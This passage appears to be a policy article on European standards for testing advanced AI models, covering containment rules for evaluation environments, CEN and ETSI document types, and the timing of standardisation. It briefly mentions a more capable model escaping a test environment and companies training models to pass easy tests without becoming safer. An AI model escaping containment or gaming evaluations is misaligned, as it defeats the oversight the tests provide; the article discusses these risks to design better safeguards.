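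Some of the test environments in the incidents of summer 2026 were misconfigured, so exercises meant to be harmless had real victims. Preventing this does not require agreement on how to measure a dangerous capability. A containment standard could require testers to block all outside connections by default, use no real passwords, watch the model while it runs and have a way to stop it quickly. It could also require a separate team to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before the test.

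Standards bodies should probably start with containment. The risk arises from the test itself, and engineers already know a lot about isolating computers. A committee could write most of the rules as requirements for the test environment. Another team can inspect that environment, so these rules are also easier to reconcile with the checklist than rules about the testers' skill. They would still need regular revision, because a model better at hacking may escape from an environment that contained its predecessor.

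If part of such a standard were weak, the Commission could still cite the rest. In 2025 it cited EN 18031, a set of cybersecurity standards for radio equipment, with restrictions. For example, manufacturers get no presumption of conformity for a device that lets users go without a password where the standard covers passwords. The Commission could likewise cite an AI testing standard's rules on reporting and statistics but exclude a weak clause on thresholds.

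### Faster documents than a European standard

Standards bodies also publish documents that need less agreement:

| Document | Who approves it | Possible presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| European standard | National bodies, after a public enquiry | Yes, if the Commission requested and cited it |
| CEN technical specification | National bodies, without a compulsory public enquiry | No |
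| CEN workshop agreement | The people and organisations that take part in the workshop | No |

A technical specification suits a subject that is still changing, because CEN reviews it after three years and countries can keep national standards that conflict with it. A workshop agreement can be quicker, often taking about a year, and anyone with an interest can join the workshop. The evaluators who know most about dangerous capabilities could therefore take part without a seat on a national committee. But a developer could also fill the workshop with its allies, because there is no national vote to prevent this.

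A technical specification can become a full standard fairly quickly. ETSI published basic security requirements for AI as a technical specification in April 2025 and turned them into a European standard within about a year. Providers can use a specification before it becomes a standard, and an authority can treat it as evidence of good practice.

A provider that follows a technical specification still carries the burden of proof, but the Commission's October 2026 proposal could change this. According to The Brussels Times, the proposal would allow "interim outputs" to support conformity and permit wider use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions. It would also let other standards developers contribute when the need is urgent or highly specialised. Eunews reports that the Commission could send some requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and that deadlines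 would be binding.

This could give specialist evaluators a more direct role in writing AI tests, but it could also give legal weight to methods that fewer people have checked. If nobody knows how to measure a capability, a committee may meet a binding deadline by leaving that part of its document vague.

### The risks of moving too early and too late

The Commission has requested standards in some areas that have no state of the art, as adamleonsmith points out. A committee that has to produce a test in such an area may choose one that is easy to run. Companies will then train their models to pass it, which will raise their scores even if the models are no less dangerous. The presumption of conformity would protect these companies until an authority proved the test inadequate.

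An early mistake can also last a long time. The EU's cigarette limits still rely on smoking machine settings that predate the widespread use of ventilated filters. According to adamleonsmith, the revision of EN 197-1, the European cement standard, has taken more than a decade, and he suggests that AI may be a little harder to standardise than cement.

Waiting to standardise also has drawbacks. Before the EN 18031 standards arrived in 2025, nearly all manufacturers affected by the new cybersecurity rules for radio equipment had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body. For AI, the EU instead postponed the duties for high-risk systems. This gave companies more time to prepare, but people affected by hiring or credit software have to wait longer for protection.

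For the most capable general-purpose models, whose duties already apply, the cost of waiting is that companies' results remain hard to compare.

The case for standardising early is strongest for reporting and containment, because a mistake there does little harm. If the reporting format requires the wrong details, companies waste some effort and the committee can add the right ones later. A weak pass mark is more dangerous because it can allow the release of a model that should have been withheld. If a committee standardises a capability test, it could include an expiry rule, for example that a low-risk finding no longer counts once experts have shown that better prompts or tools substantially raise the same model's score. The test would then lose its effect without a new round of drafting and voting.
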